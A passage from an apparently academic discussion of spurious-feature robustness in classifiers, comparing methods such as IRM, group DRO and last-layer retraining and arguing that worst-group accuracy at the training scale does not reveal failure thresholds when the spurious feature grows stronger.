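The tests of margin control, last-layer retraining, IRM and group DRO described here changed how often the spurious feature agreed with the label, but did not strengthen the feature beyond its training range. The duplication experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues comes closest to testing a remedy against a stronger spurious feature, because its control sets have the group proportions that oversampling would restore in the skewed sets. Networks trained on the balanced control sets were less sensitive to changes in the feature's scale, but were still affected by them.

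Good worst-group accuracy at the training scale is not enough to tell whether the other methods reduce the failure, because classifiers that score 100% on every group of the four-point data can have very different failure thresholds.
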